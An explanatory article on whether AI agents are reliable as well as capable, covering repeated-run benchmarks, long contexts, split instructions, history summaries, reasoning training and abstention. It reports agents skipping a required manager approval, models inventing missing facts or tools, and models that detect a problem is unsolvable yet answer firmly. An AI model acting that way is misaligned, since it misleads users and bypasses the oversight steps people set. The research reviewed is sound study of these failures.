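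One question shows a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must count the ones in front with no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the model must name the color of the third letter in each word. Other questions involve simple arithmetic, everyday physics, or following an instruction that conflicts with what a model usually does.

The questions in Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam come in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). This lets the researchers test both whether a model keeps answering the same question correctly and whether it can answer slightly different versions. Their strictest measure, family pass^4, is the chance that a model answers all four versions correctly four times each,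 for 16 correct answers in total.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, and they solved every family at least once in four attempts. But they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, which requires solving a family on all four attempts, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top model. At 92.4%, it would be expected to fail at least once on about ten of the 136 families.

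The researchers define a model's reliability gap as the share of families it solves at least once in four attempts minus the share it solves all four times. Among the 18 models, the gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Each of 12 selected models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic solved at least 98.5% of families at least once, but the share solved all four times ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

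Both sides can find support in these results. The Princeton group could point out that a test of whether models can ever solve these problems would rate all 12 nearly equal, although some are far more dependable than others. Even the best model still makes mistakes on questions that most people find easy. Supporters of the capability view could reply that the best model's gap is about a tenth the size of the worst model's, and that nothing in the results suggests the gap has stopped shrinking.

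The size of the gap also depends on how many correct answers the test requires. If errors were independent, a model that was right 90% of the time would get all 16 answers right in 18.5% of families, and a model that was right 99.5% of the time would do so in 92.3%. These are almost exactly the lowest and highest results among the 12 models. A difference of 9.5 percentage points in ordinary accuracy can therefore produce a difference of about 74 points in family pass^4, even if the models don't differ in some separate property called reliability.

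A model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time, well below the 85.8% that the top five models averaged, so their mistakes must cluster in particular families. METR found the same pattern in software tasks, where many failures come from specific weaknesses rather than random slips.

Of the wrong answers, 73% were to questions that depend on seeing a picture correctly. Letting models reason for longer helped much less on these questions than on those about text and symbols. An agent that works mainly with text and databases may therefore do better on its weakest tasks than the overall figures suggest, while one that operates a computer by looking at the screen may do worse.

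The researchers also selected questions that models had gotten wrong, so models probably do better on easy questions in general than on this exam. They drew up a list of basic skills from failures that people had shared on social media. They then wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. Each question also had to be simple to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising when a leading model failed it.

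This selection took place in May and June 2026 and used five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Because it did not pick out the weak spots of models released later, the newest models could look more improved than they are. The original questions are more susceptible to this effect than the variations.

The collection will probably keep growing in the same way. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google DeepMind is offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail. This is a good way to find failures, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are.

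Single questions also can't show how errors build up over many steps, or how often an agent notices a mistake and corrects it.

### Equal on an index, unequal at work

Showing that reliability lags behind capability also requires a good measure of capability, and a single number can be misleading. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles.

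Epoch AI then gave both models, and four others, tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

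The 17 points could be a difference in capability at this kind of work rather than a difference in reliability that the index failed to capture, because the test measured the quality of finished work, not whether a model produces the same quality every time. Models that are close on the index often have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares two earlier models that were two points apart overall. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics benchmarks, a record at the time, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

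GDPx, another test of professional work, reverses the order of the two newer models. It consists of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology, finance and law. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they found it weak at software engineering. So a model that disappoints one employer may be the best available for another, even if it performs consistently in both jobs.

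Epoch AI's test shows that two models can have equal scores on a broad index but different success rates on a given set of tasks. A researcher who matched models by index score and then compared their consistency would therefore still be mixing up success rate and consistency.

### Comparing models of equal accuracy

A better test would compare the consistency of models that have the same accuracy on the same tasks. If reliability follows from capability, such models should be about equally consistent. This is clearest in the kind of statistical model that Nguyen and Fithian fitted to METR's data, in which each AI has a single ability score. Two AIs with the same score have the same chance of success on every task, and therefore the same consistency. If newer models were regularly more consistent than older ones of equal accuracy, developers would be improving reliability separately from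 capability. If equally accurate models differed widely in consistency and newer ones did no better, the Princeton group would have its strongest evidence that developers need to work on reliability separately.

Two models with the same average accuracy have to be compared on the same tasks, because consistency also depends on how difficulty is spread across the tasks. An old model with 60% accuracy on easy tasks and a new one with 60% on hard tasks could differ in consistency just because one benchmark has more tasks of medium difficulty. Researchers could match two models by choosing a set of tasks on which their averages agree. They would need to choose the tasks using one batch of runs and measure consistency on a fresh batch, so that the same lucky runs don't affect both the choice and the result.

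The answer keys would need checking first, and 20 runs per task would be much better than five. Running each model in several harnesses would show whether a difference comes from the model or from its pairing with a particular harness.

The Princeton results allow a small version of this comparison, because four of the GAIA agents have similar accuracy. With 165 questions, the standard error of each outcome consistency score is at most about 0.04, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole range of their scores, and accuracy explains very little of it. That favors the Princeton view, at least for agents that fail most of their tasks. The study has no equally close match among its best agents, the ones companies are most likely to trust with unsupervised work, because the top four on GAIA span almost 11 points of accuracy.

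## Whether longer context windows make agents more reliable

An agent can only use text that fits in its context window. When a long job fills the window, the run stops or the harness removes some text, which may include a rule or result the agent needs next. An agent whose window can hold the manuals, the data and its whole history should therefore forget less and make fewer mistakes. Windows have grown quickly, from one million tokens for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024 to ten million for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025, according to Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025).

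Some tasks do need a long context window. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *ACM*, describe an agent that built up a history of 222,000 tokens while working on one research question. Its model's window held 128,000 tokens, so without some way of shortening the history, the agent would have run out of space at turn 47. The original model, which kept the full history, failed the question in all four runs.

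Many other tasks use far less text than the context window can hold. In *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on tasks in simulated phone and web apps, where the input peaked at about 12,500 tokens on average. On office and retail tasks, it peaked at about 7,000. A bigger window can't help with these tasks. The hotel agent's policy manual took up less than a tenth of the agent's window, yet the agent still skipped the manager's approval in most runs. In such cases, reliability depends on how well the model uses text that already fits.

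### Longer inputs and average accuracy

The best-known test of long inputs hides one sentence in a long document and asks the model about it. Leading models score almost perfectly, but Chroma considered the test too easy because the question usually repeats words from the hidden sentence. Chroma tested 18 models, keeping the question and the hidden sentence the same while adding more text around them. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the question and the sentence were less alike. Chroma works on retrieval for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in short prompts.

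Chroma also added distractors, which are sentences that resemble the answer. One question was about the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, and the answer was to write every week. A distractor gave a college professor's advice to write every day. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop was larger for longer inputs.

In a more realistic test, models answered 306 questions about a user's past chats. They saw either the whole history, averaging 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, averaging 300. Every family of models did better with the short version. Letting models reason first raised their scores on both versions but did not close the gap. When Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 failed, they often replied that they could not find the answer, which a user can catch much more easily than a confident wrong answer. GPT models were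 the most likely to give confident wrong answers when distractors were present.

A model that fails a problem when the input is long may have missed the relevant passage, or found it and used it badly. To separate these causes, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put the facts of each problem at the start of the input, the question at the end, and essays in between. In a separate test, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, yet its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2%.

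The researchers then replaced the essays with blank space, and finally masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. This left the model with the same text as in the short version, but spaced further apart. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's score on a programming test still fell from 57.3% to 7.3%. Across four tasks and two small open models, the smallest loss was 7.9 points. Distraction therefore can't be the whole cause. Du and colleagues point to earlier research that attributes the problem to training, which gives models much more practice with some positions in a text than with others. This might also be why models follow an instruction less reliably as the text after it grows.

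Larger commercial models lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost seven points on math word problems, three on programming and one on multiple-choice questions, while Gemini 2.0 gained six points on the math problems. (The published figures for Claude are identical for two unrelated tasks, which looks like a copying error.) The large losses therefore apply mainly to small models of that period, and 30,000 tokens is a short input by current standards.

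Both Chroma and Du et al. report average accuracy but did not measure consistency, and Chroma set the temperature to zero wherever it could. If a longer input lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 75%, the model may now fail certain tasks every time, or it may sometimes fail tasks that it used to pass every time. The second outcome is harder for a company to plan around.

An experiment could test whether longer inputs make agents fail tasks every time or only some of the time. Researchers would pad the history of each task with irrelevant material to 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 tokens, and run every task 20 times at each length. They would count the tasks that the agent always fails and those with mixed results. To measure the effect of the larger window, they could run one model on jobs with very long histories, both with its full window and with a cap of 128,000 tokens. Comparing old and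 new models that are equally accurate on the unpadded tasks would show whether newer models stay more consistent as inputs grow.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured consistency. Most of its conversations were short, so it provides little evidence about very long inputs, but it shows what happens when a model has to work from a growing conversation history.

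The researchers took 600 instructions from existing tests of programming, database queries, tool calls, math and writing, and split each into pieces. One math problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives at most one more fact per turn. GPT-4o mini played the user. Fifteen models attempted every instruction ten times in each form, which produced more than 200,000 conversations.

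Average scores fell by 39% when the instructions were split across several messages. Listing all the pieces in one message gave 95% of the original score, so rewording explains little of the loss. Splitting the instructions across just two messages was enough to lower scores in the two models tested this way.

To find out what kind of loss this was, Laban and colleagues calculated two figures from the ten scores for each instruction. Aptitude is the 90th percentile, or roughly how well the model does on a good run. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th percentile and the 10th, or between a good run and a bad one. They illustrate the difference with a model that attempts ten pass-or-fail tasks ten times each. The model averages 90% with full instructions and 60% with split ones, but the fall could come about in several ways:

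| | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability | Tasks passed in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions: nine tasks always pass, one never does | 90 | 90 | 0 | 9 |
| Split: six always pass, four never do | 60 | 60 | 0 | 6 |
| Split: nine pass in six or seven runs, one never does | 60 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Split: three always pass, five pass in six runs, two never do | 60 | 80 | 50 | 3 |

The real results were closest to the last row. (The paper gives an unreliability of 60 for that row, but by its own definition the figure is 50.) Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. With split instructions, a model's scores on its good and bad runs at the same task differed by about 50 points. So most of the loss came from tasks that the models could still do, but only on some runs.

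Aptitude and unreliability don't separate capability from reliability as cleanly as their names suggest. Under the usual percentile calculation, a task that a model passes in two to eight of ten runs scores 100 for both. If a model's chance of success fell from 95% to 50% on every task, its aptitude would barely change, even though its average success rate would almost halve. Aptitude is close to pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k runs. Someone who measures capability by the average success rate could fairly say that the models became less capable in conversation, and less consistent as a result.

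With full instructions, the models with the highest aptitude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also the least erratic, as the capability view predicts. With split instructions, the strong models were about as erratic as the weak ones. Greater capability therefore made models more dependable when they received full instructions, as in most benchmarks, but not when instructions were split, which is common in practice but seldom tested.

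Reducing the randomness of word choice did not solve the problem, since one different word early in a conversation can change everything that follows. Setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 with full instructions, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 when the instructions were split across a conversation.

Part of the problem is that models answer too soon. On the programming and math tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they first proposed a solution in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. A model that answers early has to assume the missing facts, and it then tends to build on that answer even after the user has supplied them. (Models also repeat their own earlier mistakes when they carry out long plans.) Models also gave too much weight to the first and last turns, so facts from the middle had less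 influence on the answer.

A further test supports the idea that a model's old answers hurt its performance when they stay in the context. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6 when the user restated every fact in one last message, but it scored 90.9 when given the same facts in a new conversation. The model had all the information in both cases, so the remaining gap of 14 points probably comes from the earlier exchange.

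### Newer models

Studies from 2026 still find that models perform worse when a question is spread over several turns. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before answering and found them less accurate and less reliable in this setting. At least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance, so the loss isn't inevitable.

Other studies use more natural conversations, but their comparisons are less controlled. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5 fell from 75.2 on opening questions to 59.0 on the first follow-ups, while GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5 lost more points but still scored higher. However, the follow-ups are different questions and may be harder. In *ToolTurns* (2026), which tested agents with tools, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 74.7% to 68.6% by the second follow-up. The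 grader did not see the tool results from earlier requests, so some correct answers may have looked unsupported.

Models can also break working code when programmers ask for one change after another. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed six models through eight rounds of changes to 542 programs. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost something that had worked before. The largest losses usually came in the second or third round, and the models rarely repaired them later. Models that did well at the start did not necessarily lose less in later rounds.

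These results confirm the fall in average scores better than Laban and colleagues' finding that the spread between runs doubled, because most of them don't come from comparing repeated runs of the same conversation.

Training can remove much of the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained small open models to handle split instructions and recovered 75% to 100% of the loss on math problems, although the smallest model became worse at ordinary single-message problems. This fits the Princeton group's argument that developers can improve reliability by working on it directly. It also shows that the weakness isn't a fixed limit of language models. A developer who trains on enough realistic conversations might remove it without aiming to improve reliability.

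### Shortening the history

If long or cluttered histories cause errors, the harness can give the model less to read. Laban and colleagues advise users to collect everything they have said into one message and start a new conversation. Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant facts, then solve the problem from that copy alone. When the prompt contained about 26,000 tokens of filler, this method raised the math score of Mistral 7B, a small open model, from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most about four points on a different test. Both remedies depend on someone, or the model, being able to tell which facts matter.

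An agent in the middle of a job can't easily start over, because its history records what it has already done. Many harnesses therefore have a model summarize the history whenever it grows past a limit, and the agent continues from the summary. To measure how this affects repeated runs, Min and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna three times on each task in each of three setups: with its full history, with the standard summaries of the agent program OpenClaw, and with summaries written from improved instructions. Each cell gives the average success rate, then pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three runs.

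| Tasks | Full history | Standard summaries | Improved summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated apps (AppWorld) | 84.1% / 78.6% | 78.6% / 68.5% | 84.7% / 79.8% |
| Office work (OfficeBench) | 82.1% / 75.8% | 76.5% / 65.3% | 81.1% / 70.5% |
| Retail customer service (τ²-bench) | 85.8% / 72.5% | 74.2% / 55.0% | 80.8% / 62.5% |

Standard summaries lowered the average by 6 to 12 points and pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three runs, by 10 to 18. In a separate test on 90 app tasks, as limits tightened, the share of tasks the agent solved in all three runs fell much faster than the share it solved at least once, which still covered most of the tasks.

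To improve the summaries, the team first looked for harmful ones. It restored the apps to their state just before a summary, then let the agent continue several times with the full history and several times with the summary. Of 197 summaries tested this way, only 11 lowered the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. The team then had a language model analyze the harmful cases and rewrite the instructions for writing summaries. On the app tasks, the new summaries did slightly better than the full history, but the difference in pass^3 was two tasks out of 168, which could easily be chance. The full history still had a clearly higher pass^3 in the other two sets.

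An earlier paper by the same team, *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), investigated why summaries cause problems. Missing facts explained only part of the trouble, because the agent could look them up again in the apps. The researchers think a summary also makes the agent lose track of which step it has reached. A full record shows each action followed by its result, while a summary describes past progress and future plans in general terms.

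They tested this by sampling the agent's next action ten times at the point where it should finish. Under the tightest limit, the agent stopped 44.6% of the time with a summary, 66.6% with the full history and 77.2% with only the most recent steps kept word for word. But dropping everything older is risky. In the later tests on app tasks, when the harness did this, GPT-5.6 Luna solved only 45.2% of the tasks in all three runs.

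In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) also found that shortening an agent's history can make the agent less reliable. Nine mostly older models worked through artificial tasks such as keeping track of account balances. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about a third with the full history and by half with a shortened one. Shortening the history also removed some of the model's earlier work, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length.

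A harness can avoid some of this loss by keeping the original text. In the ACM system of Li, Ming and colleagues, the agent decides when to summarize, and the harness saves the full messages to a file. When the agent later needs a detail, it can ask a second model, which reads the saved messages and returns the relevant part. On a set of research questions, these tools raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, from 57.0% to 63.5%. Training the model to use them raised it to 72.7%. Over four runs per question, the training substantially increased the share of questions the model got right every time (pass^4) but only modestly increased the share it got right at least once (pass@4), so most of the benefit was in consistency.

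The training also had the small model imitate a much larger one in everything it wrote, so better context management may not explain the whole gain. But the researchers found that general ability alone did not lead a model to manage its context. GPT-5.5, a far stronger model, had the same tools and almost never used them.

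## Whether more reasoning makes agents more reliable

An agent can make mistakes even when its context window contains all the information it needs. More reasoning gives it a chance to catch them. The hotel agent might reread the policy, notice that a room change needs a manager's approval, and stop. An agent that has already made a mistake might notice an odd tool result and check its earlier steps.

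More reasoning could also make an agent less reliable. Longer reasoning has more points at which two runs can diverge. It also gives the model more chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one, for example by assuming that a manager would approve.

### How reasoning models learn

Developers train reasoning models mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a math or programming problem many times, writing out its reasoning and a final answer each time. A verifier, such as an answer key or a set of software tests, gives each attempt 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the model more likely to write text like that in the attempts that earned points. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a habit such as double-checking becomes more common mainly because attempts that include it succeed more often.

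This training raises the average reward, which is the same as pass@1. Pass@1 can rise because the model solves new problems or because it more often solves problems it could already sometimes solve. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these apart by giving open models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem, before and after the training.

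With one attempt, the trained models did better than the original (base) models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of math problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts. The researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest school math problems it could solve. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result.

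An invented example with two problems shows how both results can be true:

| | Success on problem X | Success on problem Y | pass@1 | pass@100 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 40% | 22.5% | 99.7% | 0.5% |
| After training | 0% | 95% | 47.5% | 50% | 39% |

On this reading, training made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but it stopped solving some that it used to solve occasionally. A company that runs its agent once per customer would prefer the trained model. Supporters of the capability view can reply that the average success rate, which doubled, is also a measure of capability.

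### Does the finding hold for agents and newer models?

Some later work agrees with Yue and colleagues. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes how training can wipe out rare correct solutions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers a model gives without reshaping how it internally represents arithmetic errors.

Other results suggest that the loss depends on the training method. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a small Qwen3 model stayed ahead of its base version at every number of attempts up to 32, although with one standard method its lead shrank from 23 points to 7. The base model might still have overtaken it with a few hundred attempts. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) changed how many attempts the model makes at each training problem, which raised pass@1024 on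 a math competition by up to 13.3 points over the usual training and left pass@1 about the same. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), a model's pass@k before training does not limit what it can achieve afterwards.

Agents may also differ from models that only answer questions, because they can look up what they don't know. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to use a search tool and gave it 64 attempts at each question. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The trained agent solved 81 of 100 such questions at least once, compared with 77 before training, while its success rate on a single attempt barely changed. Yue and colleagues found the opposite. The agent solved only five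 questions that it hadn't solved before training, and failed one that it had, which could easily be chance. But the result was the same for questions with two independent searches, which makes chance less likely.

Outsiders can't repeat these comparisons on the leading models of 2026, because the companies don't release the versions from before this training. Li and colleagues' business tasks provide indirect evidence. The average score rose from 46.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 58.3% for GPT-6 Astra, while pass^20, the share of tasks solved in all 20 attempts, rose from 11.8% to 46.9%. Most of the improvement was therefore in reliability, but it may not come from reasoning, because the two models differ in many other ways. Other recent models remain erratic. Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was 17.6%.

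### Better at recovering than at avoiding mistakes

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, trained small models on two multi-turn tasks. One was programming, and the other was FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid of ice without falling into a hole. They then put the base and trained versions of one model in identical situations and compared the next step each took.

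The trained model chose the better next step in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the game situations. When the researchers planted a mistake in the previous step, it chose the better next step about two thirds of the time on both tasks. After these planted mistakes, it finished 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model, and 51.3% of the games, compared with 38.6%.

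Recovery takes extra turns. When Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few turns, the trained models lost most of their advantage and did worse than the base models on some tasks. Varying the turn limit during training improved their performance under both tight and generous limits.

Recovery also works only when the agent can undo its mistakes. It can usually undo a change to code but often can't reverse a refund. This kind of training may therefore raise benchmark success rates without making an agent safer to trust with payments.

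### Random and systematic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail in the same way each time or in a different way on each run. They were interested in the risk from very advanced AI. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal calls for different precautions from one that causes accidents by behaving erratically. Their method applies equally well to everyday reliability. It splits a model's error into two parts:

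error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when all of its error comes from variation between runs.

For coding tasks, the researchers applied this to the tests that check a program. If a share p of runs passes a test, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives p. Over many tests, error-incoherence is therefore the chance that a test failed in one run would be passed in another. The hotel agent, which followed the approval rule in a quarter of its runs, would score 0.25 on that rule. An agent that broke the rule once in 20 runs would score 0.95, so a high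 score doesn't mean an agent is unreliable.

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, collecting at least 30 answers to each. For the science and general knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance in those answers reflects sensitivity to the prompt rather than chance differences between identical runs.

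Errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. The researchers therefore split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was much more incoherent, though about equally accurate. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes incoherence, since a model may write more on runs where its reasoning is already confused.

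By contrast, setting models to a higher reasoning effort raised accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger reasoning budget gives a model more chances to backtrack and correct itself. An unusually long run is therefore a reason to check the result, but it doesn't justify lowering the effort setting.

Model size also had mixed effects on how consistent errors were. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. Both bias and variance fell on these questions, but bias fell faster. If a larger model cuts bias from 30 points to 5 and variance from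 10 to 5, its error-incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%, but it is more dependable because its total error falls from 40 points to 10.

The team also trained much smaller models to find the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step, and found the same pattern. The larger ones learned to aim for the lowest point faster than they learned to move toward it steadily.

When o4-mini answered science questions, averaging E answers cut the variance to 1/E of its original size and left the bias unchanged, as statistics predicts. Voting has the same limit. The researchers add that an agent acting in the world usually can't reset everything and try again.

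These models date from 2025, but random failures remain common in newer ones. In the results of Li and colleagues, GPT-5.2 failed 77 of 507 tasks in all 20 runs, but 72% of its failed runs were on tasks that it solved in at least one of the 20. For Qwen3.8-27B, the share was 78%. In METR's software tests, by contrast, repeated runs of the same model usually had the same result. How random an agent's failures are seems to depend a good deal on the kind of work.

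### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which reasoning makes models worse. In one, the model is told that you have an apple and an orange, given irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest attempts to 30% on its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied less.

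The models' written reasoning shows them getting distracted, considering the simple answer, then returning to the irrelevant details, apparently because they were trying to use everything in the prompt. In another task, predicting students' grades, longer reasoning led some models to replace sensible assumptions with factors that sounded plausible but didn't matter. Giving the models a few worked examples largely fixed this.

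On logic puzzles, a model's longer attempts were generally less accurate than its shorter ones, but asking for more reasoning did not cause a similar decline in most models. Hägele and colleagues saw the same difference between longer reasoning that a model produces on its own and longer reasoning that a user requests.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose a weakness, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. Their results show that longer reasoning can make performance worse, but not how often it does in ordinary work. The fruit questions mainly test robustness to irrelevant text, which matters for agents because they read a lot of it in emails, web pages and search results.

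In 2026, researchers were still finding that models reason for longer than they need to. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026), which covers newer reasoning models and questions with images, distinguishes reasoning that only wastes time from reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one. Stopping a model early saves money in the first case and prevents an error in the second.

### Questions a model should decline

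A dependable agent also has to notice when it can't do what someone asks. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as asked. For example, a dog's owner states a dose in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A good agent would ask for the weight or explain that the answer depends on it.

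The researchers compared two open reasoning models with the ordinary models these were built from. The reasoning models declined unanswerable questions 24% less often on average, and they often invented the missing fact. They were worse at declining even in math and science, where reasoning training had made them more accurate. Letting them reason longer raised accuracy further but either didn't change their ability to decline or made it worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

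Training may explain this. If only a right answer earns a point, a model can gain by guessing but not by admitting ignorance. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect this kind of cause. They found that a separate series of open models became worse at declining to answer at the training stage when developers introduced verifiable rewards. The models' reasoning often included doubts, but their final answers were still firm. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally detect that a problem can't be solved but don't report this in their answers.

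Just as models can invent facts, agents may invent actions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that Yin and colleagues found that reasoning training makes models more likely to call tools that don't exist or don't fit the request, even when they train only on math problems. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested recent agents on tasks with unclear details. When the goal was ambiguous, one model, GLM-5.3, succeeded at least once in three runs on 52.6% of tasks but in all three on only 11.5%. One would expect a result like this if the agent made a new guess about the user's meaning in each run.

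Newer models still have trouble declining to answer questions they can't answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on questions about images that didn't contain the answer. Claude declined 1.2% of the time and GPT-5 4.9%. When the prompt strongly encouraged declining, the rates rose to 41.5% and 37.2%. AbstentionBench also found that a better prompt helps. The weakness also seems fairly easy to change through training. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that a single training example is enough to change when a reasoning model declines, and *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding shorter reasoning helps.

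Rewarding a model only for its final answer can also make it harder to audit. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) found that such training raised the accuracy of models that work with images, but not the share of answers that were both right and supported by the model's reasoning. Someone who checks an agent's work by reading its reasoning would see more right answers with faulty explanations.

### Training for the same result every time

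Since ordinary training rewards average success, developers could try rewarding repeated success instead. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p. The table shows how many points each measure gains on that problem when p rises by one point, with k set to 8.

| Measure | Formula | When p is 10% | When p is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| pass@8 | 8(1 − p)⁷ | 3.8 | almost 0 |
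| pass^8 | 8p⁷ | almost 0 | 3.8 |

Training for pass@8 would concentrate on problems that the model rarely solves, and training for pass^8 on those it nearly always solves. *Beyond the Mean* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares several training objectives for reasoning models, all of which target either the average or the first success rather than pass^k. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how training for pass@k can lower pass@1. Training for pass^k would probably have a different drawback, because the model would learn almost nothing from problems it usually fails.

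*Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (2025) comes close to a direct test. It tests a change to how training treats the stretches of reasoning where a model is most certain of its words. In two small math models, the change raised the average score of the worst of 32 answers to each problem by 6.1 and 7.8 points, and it reduced the spread between answers. When answers are either right or wrong, this worst-answer score is the same as pass^32. The models were tested on math problems, so the result may not carry over to agents.

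Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, trained agents for consistency. Their method compares two runs of the same task and scores each pair of actions 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. A small network learns to predict how much future runs will disagree from any given point, and the agent is rewarded for keeping the predicted disagreement low. The reward doesn't depend on whether the agent succeeds.

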